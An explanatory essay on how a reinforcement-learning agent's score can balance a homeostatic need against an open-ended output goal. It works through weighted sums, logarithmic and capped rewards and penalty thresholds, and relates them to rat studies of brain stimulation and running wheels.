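# Combining bounded homeostatic needs with unbounded performance objectives in one agent

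## What does it mean for one agent to have both needs and open-ended goals?

Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps internal conditions, such as temperature, blood sugar and water, within narrow limits. Researchers in neuroscience and artificial intelligence have applied the idea to learning agents, which are programs or models of animals that act, observe the result and adjust what they do next. Most agents that people build for practical use also have an open-ended goal, such as packing boxes or earning money, where no amount is too much. Giving one agent both kinds of goal makes them hard to balance, because the agent's possible loss from neglecting its internal condition may be limited, while its possible gain from the open-ended goal is not.

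A need is a variable that the agent should keep near a target, where too little and too much are both bad. The target value is the need's set point. A performance objective is a goal with no natural limit, of which more always counts as better. Take an agent with one of each. Its energy level, n, can lie anywhere between 0 and 2 and has a set point of 1. Its output, x, is the number of boxes it has packed, and x can grow without limit. Straying from the set point costs the agent a need loss of

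w × (n − 1)²

where w is a fixed positive number that sets how heavily the need counts. With w = 10, an agent at n = 1 loses nothing, an agent at 0.8 loses 0.4 and an agent at 0.6 loses 1.6, so the second slip of 0.2 costs three times as much as the first. The worst cases are an empty agent (n = 0) and a completely overfilled one (n = 2). Either costs 10.

Adding 0.2 to the agent's energy helps when the level is 0.6, since the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.4. At 1 the same addition raises the loss, because an overfed animal or an overcharged battery is in worse condition even if nothing else has changed. With output, the thousandth box counts as much as the first. Packing it may wear out a gripper or drain the battery, but that damage shows up in other variables, and x still rises by one.

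A need also differs from a minimum. The foraging animal in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) has to gather enough energy to last the night and has no use for the largest possible haul. The economist Herbert Simon's word for behaviour of this kind, organised around a level that is good enough, was satisficing. A pure satisficer is indifferent to surplus, though, whereas an agent with a set point has a reason to avoid it. (Some models use a comfortable range in place of a single target value, with a penalty only outside the range. The set point is then the limiting case where the range has shrunk to nothing.)

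### Reward, policy and the weighted sum

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its state (here, its energy level and the locations of the boxes and the charger), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward over time. A good policy will therefore give up ten steps of packing to reach the charger if a charged agent packs enough extra boxes afterwards.

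When the task has no end, that total can be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing policies. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step from now and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps from now. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 10. Discounting limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks, but not how large the reward at any one step can be, so it doesn't turn x into a bounded goal.

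Since the reward is one number, a designer who wants two goals has to merge them somehow. The plainest way is a weighted sum: multiply each objective by a fixed number and add the results. With a weight of 1 on output, the agent's score is

x − 10 × (n − 1)²

and the 10 acts as an exchange rate between boxes and energy. A shift that packs 3 boxes while energy slips from 1 to 0.8 scores 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, so the agent takes the shift. Nothing has gone wrong here! All work uses energy, and a design that forbade every dip below the set point would forbid work.

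*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of how artificial agents might regulate internal variables such as energy, heat and wear, writes the combined reward as the task reward minus λ times a homeostatic cost, where λ plays the part of w. The review suggests that this may ensure that success at the task cannot make up for severe internal instability. But subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough task reward can still outweigh the cost.

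Subtracting a penalty for unmet needs from the task reward puts both on one scale, where a large enough task reward outweighs any bounded penalty. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a similar sum of a task reward and a weighted reward for relieving three simulated needs, but the task reward could never exceed 1.

### Drive and drive-reduction reward

Rewarding an agent for relieving a need is an old idea in psychology. Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on it in the 1940s, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014) gave it a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They started from a gap between two bodies of theory. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to get reward but takes the reward as given. Theories of homeostasis describe what the body has to hold steady but explain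 little about how an animal learns a complicated strategy for doing so.

Keramati and Gutkin treat the animal's internal condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each need. Drive is a number measuring how far that point lies from the set points. To compute it, take each need's deviation from its set point, raise it to some power, add up the results and take a root of the sum:

D = (Σ |set point − current value|^p)^(1/q)

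The powers p and q are free parameters. With p = 2, q = 1 and a weight in front, the drive of an agent with a single need is exactly the need loss of the running example. Drive-reduction reward is then the fall in drive from one step to the next:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the agent starts at n = 0.4, where its drive is 3.6, and takes four equal charges of 0.2. The first lowers the drive to 1.6 and earns a reward of 2.0. The second earns 1.2, and the third, which brings the agent to its set point, earns 0.4. The fourth takes n past the set point to 1.2 and earns −0.4. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes the same pattern in food, where a nutrient that rewards a hungry animal punishes one at or past its optimum. This is why agents of this type stop when their need is met. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, thirsty animals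 working a key for water responded less and less as they approached the set point, and stopped once they reached it.

The choice of powers matters when there are several needs. If p is greater than q and q is greater than 1, a severe deficit in one need makes relieving another less rewarding. With p = 3 and q = 2, removing a food deficit of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.35 if the animal has all the water it needs, but only about 0.06 if its water is 1 below the set point. Keramati and Gutkin cite hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour as a real case. In this form, the effect doesn't extend to output, because output isn't in the formula for drive. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system behind them, and they leave the extension to other rewards, such as social rewards and novelty, as a challenge for the future. A designer who adds x to a drive-reduction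 reward therefore has to decide, without help from the theory, how much weight to give x relative to drive reduction.

A smooth drive function also fails to capture how animals respond to risk. Under the squared loss, the agent avoids risk. At n = 1, a gamble that moves energy up or down by 0.4 with equal chances gives a loss of 1.6 either way, while standing still gives no loss. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* cites studies in which animals expecting to fall short of their requirement tended to prefer the variable food source, while animals expecting to meet it tended to prefer the reliable one. That makes sense if falling short means dying before morning, because a reliable meal that is too small would not save the animal. The squared loss does not rise sharply at the point of death. In the example, running empty gives a loss of 10, only a bit worse than the 8.1 at n = 0.1.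 Using this loss for a need that can kill the agent therefore treats its death as a finite loss.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, if the agent discounts the future, the policy that collects the most drive-reduction reward is the one that minimizes discounted deviations from the set point. Without discounting the result fails, because a later recovery can fully make up for any earlier deficit.

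### Why put both in one agent?

An agent with only needs can still be active. Yoshida and colleagues point to simulations in which bodies trained only to regulate their internal states learned to move about because they had to reach food. Such an agent could even pack boxes if it received battery charge for doing so. But it would pack only as many as its energy required and stop at n = 1, even if goods remained unpacked. This makes it a poor worker for the warehouse's owner. Safety researchers find the same tendency to come to rest attractive, which explains much of the interest in homeostatic agents.

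An agent with only a performance objective has the opposite fault, because packing another box always raises its score. It will still look after its battery up to a point, since it can't pack boxes without power. But energy is only a means to that end, so the agent will use it up whenever doing so yields more boxes. If the job ends tonight, the best policy may be to finish the last box with the battery at zero. That might be acceptable for a cheap robot, but not if n stands for something people value for its own sake, such as the temperature of a room with patients in it.

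Designers can also make output a need, with a set point of, say, 100 boxes a day, and for many jobs they probably should. People may do something similar with money. Yoshida and colleagues cite a proposal that the financial goals people set for themselves serve as set points in practice. But with a true set point, the 101st box counts as an error, which is seldom what the owner wants. A set point far out of reach, on the other hand, hardly restrains the agent. If an agent has packed 100 boxes and its target is a million, every further box counts as an improvement for as long as anyone is likely to watch it, so during that time it behaves like an agent with an open-ended goal.

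### Pihlakas's case for bounded goals

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) gives the clearest statement of how an agent should combine the two kinds of goal. The working paper presents small grid worlds for testing whether agents can handle both. It distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues for what they bring. Final goals in biology, such as food and water, are bounded, and homeostasis describes them. Instrumental and performance goals, such as money, are open-ended, and Pihlakas applies diminishing returns to them, so each further unit adds less value than the one before. For instance, if the agent values x boxes at log(x + 1), going from 9 boxes to 99 is worth only as much as going from 0 to 9. In one of the grid worlds, the agent loses points for too little or too much food and drink, and gains points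 for collecting gold coins, with no upper limit on the gold.

The division fits animals better than machines. For an animal, food is an end and money is a means to it. The owner of a packing robot mainly wants boxes packed, and the battery matters because the robot can't pack without charge. The agent's behavior depends on how its score treats needs and open-ended goals, not on what they are called, but the labels affect which of the two a designer thinks should give way. Pihlakas classes the bounded goals as safety objectives and holds that potentially infinite scores on the others should not dominate them.

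Pihlakas's main argument for bounded goals is that they lower the stakes. An agent at n = 0.9 has a need loss of 0.1, so no plan can gain it more than 0.1 on that need. The need therefore cannot justify seizing the building's whole power supply if doing so has any noticeable downside or risk. Under an unbounded objective, a plan that packs a million extra boxes gains a million, which can justify far more drastic actions. Pihlakas expects lower stakes to weaken Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. He also hypothesises that homeostasis removes the motives that would produce a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary being that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a maximiser of total welfare would give it everything.

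The argument about stakes seems arithmetically right, but it works only if extreme steps have some downside. A gain of 0.1 is small but still greater than zero, so an agent has no reason to refuse an extreme step that has no downside. More importantly, only the need has a ceiling. If x is added to it in a weighted sum, the total has no ceiling, and the agent again has a reason to pursue the million-box plan. Diminishing returns reduce that plan's value but don't cap it, at least if they are logarithmic. Pihlakas therefore proposes treating safety objectives as soft constraints, which the agent can trade away a little but whose weight rises steeply as the deviation grows, so that the pursuit of performance does not overshadow them.

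Whether that is enough depends on what counts as failure. Letting energy fall from 1 to 0.8 for 3 boxes is an ordinary trade, and the agent can recharge afterwards. The failure to worry about is outweighing, where the agent can obtain a performance gain that it values more than the total loss from neglecting the need. It then has no reason to recharge if doing so would forfeit the gain. For the agent with energy n and output x, under what weights, loss shapes and opportunities does the highest-scoring policy leave n far from 1 permanently? And how could the agent combine n and x differently so that this policy scores worse than one that looks after n, however large x can get?

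## Does an unbounded objective eventually outweigh a bounded need?

In a plain weighted sum, an unbounded objective outweighs a bounded need once neglecting the need produces enough extra output. The amount needed depends on how output enters the score. In the running example, with w = 10, total neglect lowers the agent's score by at most 10, so output outweighs the need when the extra output available only through neglect adds more than 10 to the score.

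Only the extra output that the agent gains by neglecting its need counts against that need. Suppose the agent can pack 1,000 boxes this week while keeping its energy near 1, or 1,008 boxes if it skips the charger and finishes the week empty. The first 1,000 boxes don't affect the choice because the agent packs them either way. Neglect would add 8 to its objective for the extra boxes and subtract 10 for the unmet need, so the agent recharges. If neglect brought the total to 1,011 boxes, the agent would let its energy run out to pack the extra 11. So an agent with an enormous output can keep its need well met if the two seldom conflict, and an agent with a tiny output can abandon its need for a dozen extra boxes.

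Write v(x) for the value that the score gives to x units of output. Neglect beats care when

v(output with neglect) − v(output with care) > 10

A careful plan that lets energy slip a little also has a small loss, which lowers the bar slightly. An open-ended objective is certain to pass this bar eventually only if v has no upper limit and the agent's environment keeps offering larger gains for neglecting the need. The designer chooses v but has little control over the gains, so it makes sense to ask how large a gain would be enough to pass the bar for each choice of v.

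### Linear, logarithmic and capped output

With v(x) = x and w = 10, any output over 10 boxes outweighs the need to keep the battery charged. Doubling w to 20 only raises the threshold to 20 boxes, which an agent in a large warehouse could easily exceed. A linear v also makes the agent accept very long odds. If a plan empties the battery for a one-in-a-million chance of 20 million boxes, its expected output is 20 boxes, so the agent with w = 10 takes it and almost always ends up with a flat battery and no boxes.

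Diminishing returns greatly increase the output needed to outweigh a need. Suppose v(x) = ln(1 + x), where the 1 makes zero output worth 0. An agent starting from nothing now needs more than e¹⁰ − 1 boxes, about 22,025, to outweigh an empty battery. Doubling the weight to w = 20 squares e¹⁰, which raises the threshold to about 485 million. The one-in-a-million gamble is no longer worthwhile either, because 20 million boxes are worth only 16.8, giving the gamble an expected value of about 0.000017.

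22,025 boxes isn't a fantastic number. A robot that packs 1,000 a day gets there in a little over three weeks. But the figure applies to an agent that starts from zero, and a logarithm has a property that makes things much harder for an agent that already has some output:

ln(1 + a) − ln(1 + b) = ln((1 + a) / (1 + b))

With a logarithmic objective, neglecting the need gives a higher total score only if it multiplies the stock by more than e¹⁰, about 22,026, whatever the stock's size. An agent that would have 999 boxes if it met the need would have to gather more than 22 million by neglecting it. For an agent with a long record, a logarithm therefore comes close to guaranteeing that no one-off haul will outweigh the need, because no single night's work multiplies a career total by 22,000.

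The guarantee depends on the weight of 1 in front of the logarithm, which is easy to overlook. If the owner finds the agent lazy and multiplies ln(1 + x) by 5, the factor by which output must grow before the agent will empty its battery falls from 22,026 to e², about 7.4. With a multiplier of 10, it falls to about 2.7, so the agent will empty its battery to triple its output. The logarithm and the ratio of the two weights together protect the need, so a designer who raises the output weight to improve productivity also weakens this protection, perhaps without noticing.

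The result changes if the value of output is capped, as in v(x) = 9x / (100 + x), where x is the number of boxes. A hundred boxes are worth 4.5, nine hundred are worth 8.1, and a million are worth just under 9. No quantity of boxes is worth 10, so output never outweighs the need, however long the agent runs and whatever its surroundings offer. The drawback is that the agent barely distinguishes a thousand boxes from a million (8.2 against 9.0), which is undesirable in a warehouse robot.

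A cap below 10 also protects less than it seems to. It has to apply to the total from all the open-ended goals, since boxes capped at 6 and money capped at 6 add up to 12. Even then, it prevents only total neglect. Under a cap of 9, an agent that has packed nothing yet and sees a chance to gain nearly the full 9 will accept any energy loss smaller than that gain, which means letting n fall to about 0.05. In general, under the squared loss, a cap of K can justify a shortfall of at most the square root of K/w. To keep the agent within 0.2 of its set point whatever the offer, the designer would have to cap all output at 0.4, which would make output matter very little.

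### Growth

With a logarithmic objective, the gain from neglecting a need never outweighs the need if neglect only makes the agent faster. Suppose the agent packs one box per step when it meets the need and two when it neglects it. Neglect at most doubles the total, so it raises the logarithm by at most ln 2, about 0.69. With a linear objective, the gain from the same doubling of speed outweighs the need at the eleventh step.

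When output compounds, any lasting gain in growth rate from neglecting a need eventually outweighs a fixed penalty for the neglect, even if the performance score is logarithmic. Suppose that with neglect the agent multiplies 1 + x by 1.1 at every step, and that with care its output stays constant. Each step of neglect adds ln 1.1, about 0.095, to the logarithmic score. If neglect incurs a single penalty of 10, however long it lasts, it gives the higher total score after about 105 steps. If the careful agent also grows, by 5 per cent a step, neglect gives the higher total after about 215 steps.

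The table shows how many steps it takes before neglecting a need becomes worthwhile for an agent that starts from zero and grows by 10 per cent a step only if it neglects that need.

| Weight w on the need | Linear output | Logarithmic output | Output capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 105 | never |
| 20 | 32 | 210 | never |
| 1,000 | 73 | 10,493 | never |

Raising the weight a hundredfold gives a linear agent 47 more steps of good behaviour. It gives a logarithmic agent a hundred times as many steps as before, but the good behaviour still eventually ends.

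How worrying this is depends on what x stands for. Invested money compounds, and so does a business that spends its profits on more machines, but packed boxes don't, because a packed box doesn't pack other boxes. At 1 per cent growth a day, a logarithmic agent with w = 10 would find neglect worthwhile after 1,005 days, or under three years. This calculation also assumes that the score penalises neglect only once. If it subtracted 10 at every step, a gain of 0.095 a step would never make up for it, so how the score adds up over time matters as much as the shape of v.

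### Can the loss outgrow the gain?

Pihlakas's diminishing returns on open-ended goals and steeply rising weights on needs give a reason to expect needs to dominate, contrary to the growth example. A squared need loss grows at an increasing rate as the deviation gets larger, while each further improvement in performance adds less to a logarithmic reward. The need loss has a minimum of zero, but its formula sets no maximum, so a large enough deviation should outweigh any logarithmic gain the agent is likely to encounter.

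Mathematically, this is right. If n could sink to −9, ten units below the set point, the loss would be 10 × 10² = 1,000, and neglect would have to multiply output by e¹⁰⁰⁰ to make up for it, which no known process does. Even if the objective were linear in output, and each unit of deviation added a fixed number of boxes, the loss would eventually exceed the gain because it grows with the square of the deviation. At 50 boxes per unit, the loss would exceed the gain beyond 5 units of deviation.

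But the battery level n cannot fall below 0. As n approaches 0, the loss rises at a rate of 20 per unit of energy, then stops at 10 when the battery is empty. The agent can go on neglecting its battery for a year without increasing the loss. Most homeostatic variables have similar limits. An unheated room gets no colder than the air outside, and blood sugar can fall only so far before the body dies, after which the agent can incur no further loss. So even if the loss formula is unbounded, the loss has a maximum when the variable has a minimum, and the reward from output only has to exceed that maximum to outweigh the need.

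Making the formula steeper doesn't remove the limit on the loss. With 10 × (n − 1)⁴ in place of 10 × (n − 1)², the loss at n = 0 is still 10, and the loss at n = 0.5 falls from 2.5 to 0.6. An exponential penalty can raise the maximum loss so high that no logarithmic gain would reach it in practice, but the loss is still bounded.

The argument does work for variables whose deficit can grow without limit, such as a debt or the number of days since a lift's last safety inspection. If the loss is 10 times the square of the days overdue, an inspection 100 days late produces a loss of 100,000, which far exceeds a logarithmic gain that adds 0.095 a day. Penalising the time an agent has spent with a flat battery could also work, since that time can grow without limit even though the charge cannot fall below zero. But if the agent values output linearly and output compounds, even this penalty is eventually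 outweighed, because 1.1 to the power t overtakes any multiple of t².

A designer could also choose a loss that goes to infinity as the battery nears empty, such as one proportional to −ln n. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training one language model from another's reasoning, contains a relevant theorem about what happens when the penalty for entering a forbidden region grows without limit. If the best policy in the limit has a finite value, it enters that region with probability zero. The designer then doesn't need to tune a weight, and no reward is large enough to make the agent enter the region.

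The condition about finite value is hard to meet. The paper's check is whether any available policy can satisfy the constraint, because if none can, every policy incurs the infinite penalty and the guarantee no longer holds. If the packing robot's charger fails once in a million visits, every plan carries some chance of an empty battery and so has an average score of minus infinity. The agent then has no basis for preferring a careful plan to a reckless one. Adding a barrier of this kind also changes the problem, as Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) note in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, so its best policies are no longer those of the original problem with a plain limit. A robot with a loss of −ln n will usually keep more charge than the owner asked for, and so pack fewer boxes.

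### Small shortfalls and losses with a kink

Everything so far concerns total neglect of the need. The agent usually faces smaller choices, where the shape of the loss near the set point matters more than its maximum.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose several scoring rules, one of which closely resembles the running example. It adds an untransformed performance objective to the negative square of an "alignment" objective, such as the distance of a temperature from its set point. In their examples, the agent accepts a large performance gain that causes a slight alignment shortfall, is indifferent to a similar gain when the shortfall is bigger, and refuses it when the shortfall is bigger still. They conclude that preserving alignment is generally more important under this rule than improving performance.

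That description fits the moves they drew, but whether the agent refuses a move depends on the size of the gain. In the running example, the agent accepts a slip from 1 to 0.8 for 3 boxes but refuses it for 0.3, and it would accept a slip to 0 for 11 boxes. Since the performance term is linear, the agent would accept any move it now refuses if the gain were large enough.

There is also a price so low that the agent never refuses. Near n = 1 the squared loss is almost flat, so a shortfall of 0.01 costs only 0.001, and one of 0.001 costs 0.00001. Suppose that each unit of energy the agent spends and does not replace brings in g boxes. A shortfall of d then gains g × d and costs 10 × d². The agent does best at

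d = g / 20

or at 1 if that is smaller. However small g is, d is above zero. Raising w to 1,000 gives d = g / 2,000, which is smaller but still not zero. Under a squared loss some shortfall is always worth accepting, at any finite weight.

A loss with a kink at the set point, such as 10 × |n − 1|, avoids this. The worst-case loss is still 10, but it now rises by a constant 10 per unit of shortfall, even when the shortfall is small. If g is below 10, the agent loses more than it gains from any shortfall, so it stays exactly at 1. The table shows where the energy of an agent with linear output ends up under each loss.

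| Boxes gained per unit of energy spent | Final energy, squared loss | Final energy, kinked loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The kinked agent meets its need perfectly until g passes 10, then drains its battery completely. The squared agent drifts gradually from its set point as g rises. At g = 11, emptying the battery would gain more than the full penalty for neglect, so output outweighs the need in the sense defined above. But the squared agent stops at 0.45, because draining further would lose more than it gains. At g = 11 it drains the battery completely only if the reward comes in one lump, such as a delivery that earns nothing unless the robot uses its last charge to finish it. Which failure is worse depends on the need. Drift is easier to notice and correct, whereas the kinked agent can behave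 perfectly for months and then switch without warning.

Research on safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn reward while staying within set limits, has worked out the general version of this. The key quantity is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the extra performance gained by loosening the limit by one unit, shown in the left-hand column of the table. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace a limit with a penalty that is zero inside the limit and rises in a straight line beyond it. They prove that if the weight on the penalty is at least as large as the largest multiplier, the best policies under the penalty are exactly the best policies under the limit. Milosevic and colleagues prove a matching result for a variant of the method. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, observe that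 with squared penalties, exact agreement typically requires the weight to go to infinity, and that even penalties with a kink at the limit need some regularity conditions before a finite weight is enough.

If the penalty has its kink at the set point, an agent with g = 9 never packs a box, because every box takes energy and using even the first bit adds more loss than the packing earns. The natural fix is the comfortable range. If the loss is zero between 0.8 and 1.2 and rises at 10 per unit outside that range, an agent with g below 10 spends energy freely down to 0.8 and then recharges. A hard floor at 0.8 would produce the same behaviour, and the penalty matches it as long as its weight exceeds g.

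The kink has to sit at the level the designer will tolerate. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a small example. An agent can stay where it is and get no reward, or jump, get a reward of 1 and fail. The designer accepts a small risk of failure, and under that allowance the best policy is to jump with probability 0.1. If a fixed penalty for each failure replaces the allowance, the agent always jumps when the penalty is below 10 and never jumps when it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of jumping is equally good. A fixed penalty can therefore enforce "never" but not "rarely". A penalty that starts only once the total risk exceeds the allowance would produce the right policy, but it has to apply to the policy's overall risk rather than to each failure.

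### When a fixed weight is enough

The weight is easy to set if the designer knows the largest gain neglect can bring. For example, if someone checks on the robot every evening, so that neglect can never bring in more than 300 extra boxes, then w = 301 is enough to prevent total neglect, even when output is linear.

Massiani and colleagues prove a more careful version of this for failures that end the task. They assume that the reward at each step is bounded, and that once failure has become unavoidable it arrives within some maximum time. The second assumption is needed because an agent can be doomed before it fails, like a robot with 2 per cent charge and a charger at the far end of the building. Under these assumptions, some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure wherever it can, and any larger penalty works too. They add that the result extends to failures the agent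 can recover from, such as an empty battery that someone will eventually recharge, but with a higher penalty, because the agent can go on collecting reward afterwards.

How large is large enough? *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for an agent that, after failing, receives −C at every step for ever:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the longest delay between the point of no return and the failure. For a robot that packs between 0 and 1 box a step, with γ = 0.9, C has to exceed about 1.9 if the delay is 10 steps and 193 if it is 50 steps. An agent with this discount factor counts a harm 50 steps away at about half a per cent of its size, so the designer has to set a much larger penalty to influence what the agent does. Massiani and colleagues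 find the same exponential dependence on the delay, and warn that a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large penalty. So a bounded objective can also outweigh a need, if the need's collapse comes late enough.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a similar threshold for tasks without discounting. The penalty must exceed the range of rewards per step times the longest expected duration of the task, divided by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much control the agent has over whether it ends up safe. For a robot earning 0 to 1 per step over at most 100 steps, the penalty has to exceed 100 with full control and 200 with half the control. At ten boxes a step, the reward range is ten times as large, so the thresholds rise to 1,000 and 2,000.

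Their small example shows that the agent can prefer failure even without a prize. It loses 1 point for every step and starts two steps from a safe goal and one step from an unsafe state. If entering the unsafe state also loses it 1 point, the best policy is to enter it, because failing ends the losses soonest. Any penalty greater than 2 reverses this. If the last step to the goal becomes unreliable, the penalty has to be larger, because the agent may lose points on repeated attempts. A packing robot that loses points for every hour it runs late has the same incentive to burn out early.

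Larger penalties stay safe in theory but cause problems in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties of up to 5 for stepping into lava in a grid world and found that larger ones slowed learning. Belouadah and colleagues add that large penalties make the training signal noisier and can leave the agent too cautious. In the running example, the weight that prevents a disaster once a year also makes the agent too cautious during ordinary work, even without learning. With w = 301 and a squared loss, an agent that gains 15 boxes per unit of energy lets its energy fall by only 0.025 before returning to the charger, compared with 0.75 at w = 10.

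So designers want the smallest weight that is large enough, and every formula above makes that weight depend on the size of the rewards on offer. If those change, the old weight may no longer be enough. The change can be as trivial as a unit of measurement. A designer who starts counting items where the agent used to count boxes, with 24 items to a box, has made each box worth 24 in a linear score, and half a box is now enough to outweigh an empty battery. (A logarithm is nearly immune to this when x is large, because a change of units multiplies the output of both plans by the same number.)

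Smith and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They trained agents in four small grid worlds, each with a performance reward and an alignment reward for leaving the surroundings undisturbed. They then multiplied one of the two rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and trained again with the same rule for combining them. One such rule was a sum with equal weights. In one world, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, and the quick way pushes the box into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. The agent using the sum averaged about −15 on an overall score that penalizes this. Multiplying the alignment reward by 10 did not change the score, but multiplying it by 100 raised the score to 10.9. Multiplying the performance reward by 0.01 instead raised it to 10.8.

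In another world, where the agent should close doors behind it, the plain sum averaged −0.5. The average rose to about 5.7 when alignment counted ten times as much relative to performance, but fell back to about 4 at a hundred times as much. So the best ratio differed between the two worlds. The alignment rewards in these worlds have no set point, so the results are evidence about fixed weights in general rather than needs in particular. They are also weak evidence about the squared rule, because it requires alignment rewards that never rise above zero and the test worlds did not meet that condition.

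One response is to rescale the rewards automatically. Zhang and colleagues note that the weight their theorem requires is unknown in advance and varies with the task, and that too large a weight makes their approximation worse. They therefore standardise the agent's estimates of how much better each action is than its usual behaviour, so that the estimates have roughly the same spread in every task. They report that a single fixed weight then works well across the tasks they tried. This handles a change of units, or a robot that becomes ten times faster at everything. It protects less well against a single offer a thousand times larger than any the agent has met before, which can still stand out after the rescaling. It also removes information the designer may have wanted the agent to keep, namely whether today's boxes are worth a great deal or hardly anything.

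## Do animals and people neglect their needs for open-ended rewards?

Some rats neglect their need for food in pursuit of an open-ended reward. In the 1960s, researchers found that hungry rats would pass up their only meal of the day to keep pressing a lever that sent electric current into their brains. Rats with a running wheel and one short meal a day can also run until they starve, and people in a laboratory have worked for more chocolate than they could eat. The evidence that the reward outweighed the need is strong only for the electric current, although all three cases look like examples of this.

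### Current or food

Rats will work for a burst of weak current through an electrode in certain parts of the brain, and have run uphill over hurdles and crossed an electrified grid to get it. Shizgal points out in *On the neural computation of utility* that, unlike with food, rats will work hard for this reward without first being deprived of anything, and having just had some doesn't make them want it less. The current is about as close as a laboratory can come to giving a rat an objective where more is always better.

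In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one period a day in which they could press a bar for food. During the same period, the rats could also press for rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain. Some kept pressing for the stimulation and missed the meal.

In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) put electrodes in 22 rats and kept the 16 that pressed reliably for current. These rats went without water for 23 and a half hours a day, then spent half an hour in a box with two levers on opposite walls. One lever gave a tenth of a millilitre of water and the other gave 0.3 seconds of current. The test lasted four days. After a two-week break with free food and water, the same rats repeated the procedure with food pellets in place of water.

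Rossi and Stutz counted a rat as depriving itself if its pressing for water or food stayed below half its earlier rate on all four days and showed no recovery. The same eight of the 16 rats deprived themselves of both water and food, ignoring them almost completely, while the other eight kept drinking and eating. The position of the electrode seems to explain the difference. In seven of the eight self-depriving rats, the tip lay in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres central to the brain's reward system, and in the eighth it lay in a region where those fibres converge. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle.

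A less worrying explanation is that the current may imitate the signal of a meal, so the starving rat no longer feels hungry and gives up nothing it still wants. Many of the electrodes sat in the hypothalamus, which helps to control feeding. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate in response to current there also pressed for it at a high rate.

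Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current relieved thirst or hunger, which should have made the rats press less for water and food. They had taped the timing of each rat's current during the contest, and they later gave the rat current in the same pattern while only the water or food lever worked. The rats did not press less, and those that had deprived themselves during the contest went back to eating and drinking. Rossi and Stutz conclude that the current won because it was a stronger reward, but they concede that they could not separate the strength of the reward from the position of the electrode, because the strongest effects all came from one small part of the brain.

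The playback result also fits the arithmetic of outweighing. When the current came free, a rat gained nothing by going hungry, so it ate.

Rats seem to weigh the two kinds of reward on one scale. In an experiment by Shizgal and Kent Conover, rats chose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain. They took the sugar when the current was weak, even at strengths they would work for when no sugar was offered, and took only the current when it was strong. Five of six rats also preferred sugar and current together to the current alone, so the two add up, much like the terms of a weighted sum. But the state of the body affects them differently. A gut full of sugar solution sharply lowered the value of more sugar but had little or no effect on the value of the current. A shortage of salt made salt water far more attractive but did not make the current more attractive. A need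 therefore sets the value of whatever relieves it, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of drive reduction, but the current acts at a point after that adjustment.

Rats can neglect food even for a reward whose value is limited. According to Shizgal, the value of a single burst of current to a rat rises steeply as researchers turn up the current, then levels off. With the electrode in the right place, a burst is evidently still worth more than a meal to a rat that hasn't eaten for a day.

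Current can outweigh a meal when it takes few presses, but animals favor food as the number of presses rises. Shizgal describes work by Hursh and Natelson (1981) on animals that could get a reward only in the test chamber. As each reward took more presses, the animals cut back sharply on current but largely kept up their intake of food. Recent experience matters too. In two other experiments that Shizgal reviews, thirsty rats chose current over water just after a free burst of current, and chose water when they had not had one. A fixed exchange rate between the two rewards therefore only approximates what the rats do.

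### Running wheels

Access to a running wheel seems to produce the same result without surgery. Routtenberg and Kuznesof (1967) gave ten rats free access to an activity wheel and, from the same day, let them eat for only one hour a day. The rats steadily lost weight and ran more and more, and within 14 days the experimenters had to remove all ten from the experiment. *Self-Starvation in the Rat* (Boakes, 2007) reviews this experiment and the four decades of work that followed, mostly under the name of activity-based anorexia. Rats in such studies often reach 10,000 turns of the wheel a day, about 11 km.

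Running is probably rewarding for its own sake. Almost every species researchers have tested will run in a wheel unprompted, and rats come to prefer a place where they have spent time just after running. This makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that these rats are trading food for running, as the others traded it for electrical current.

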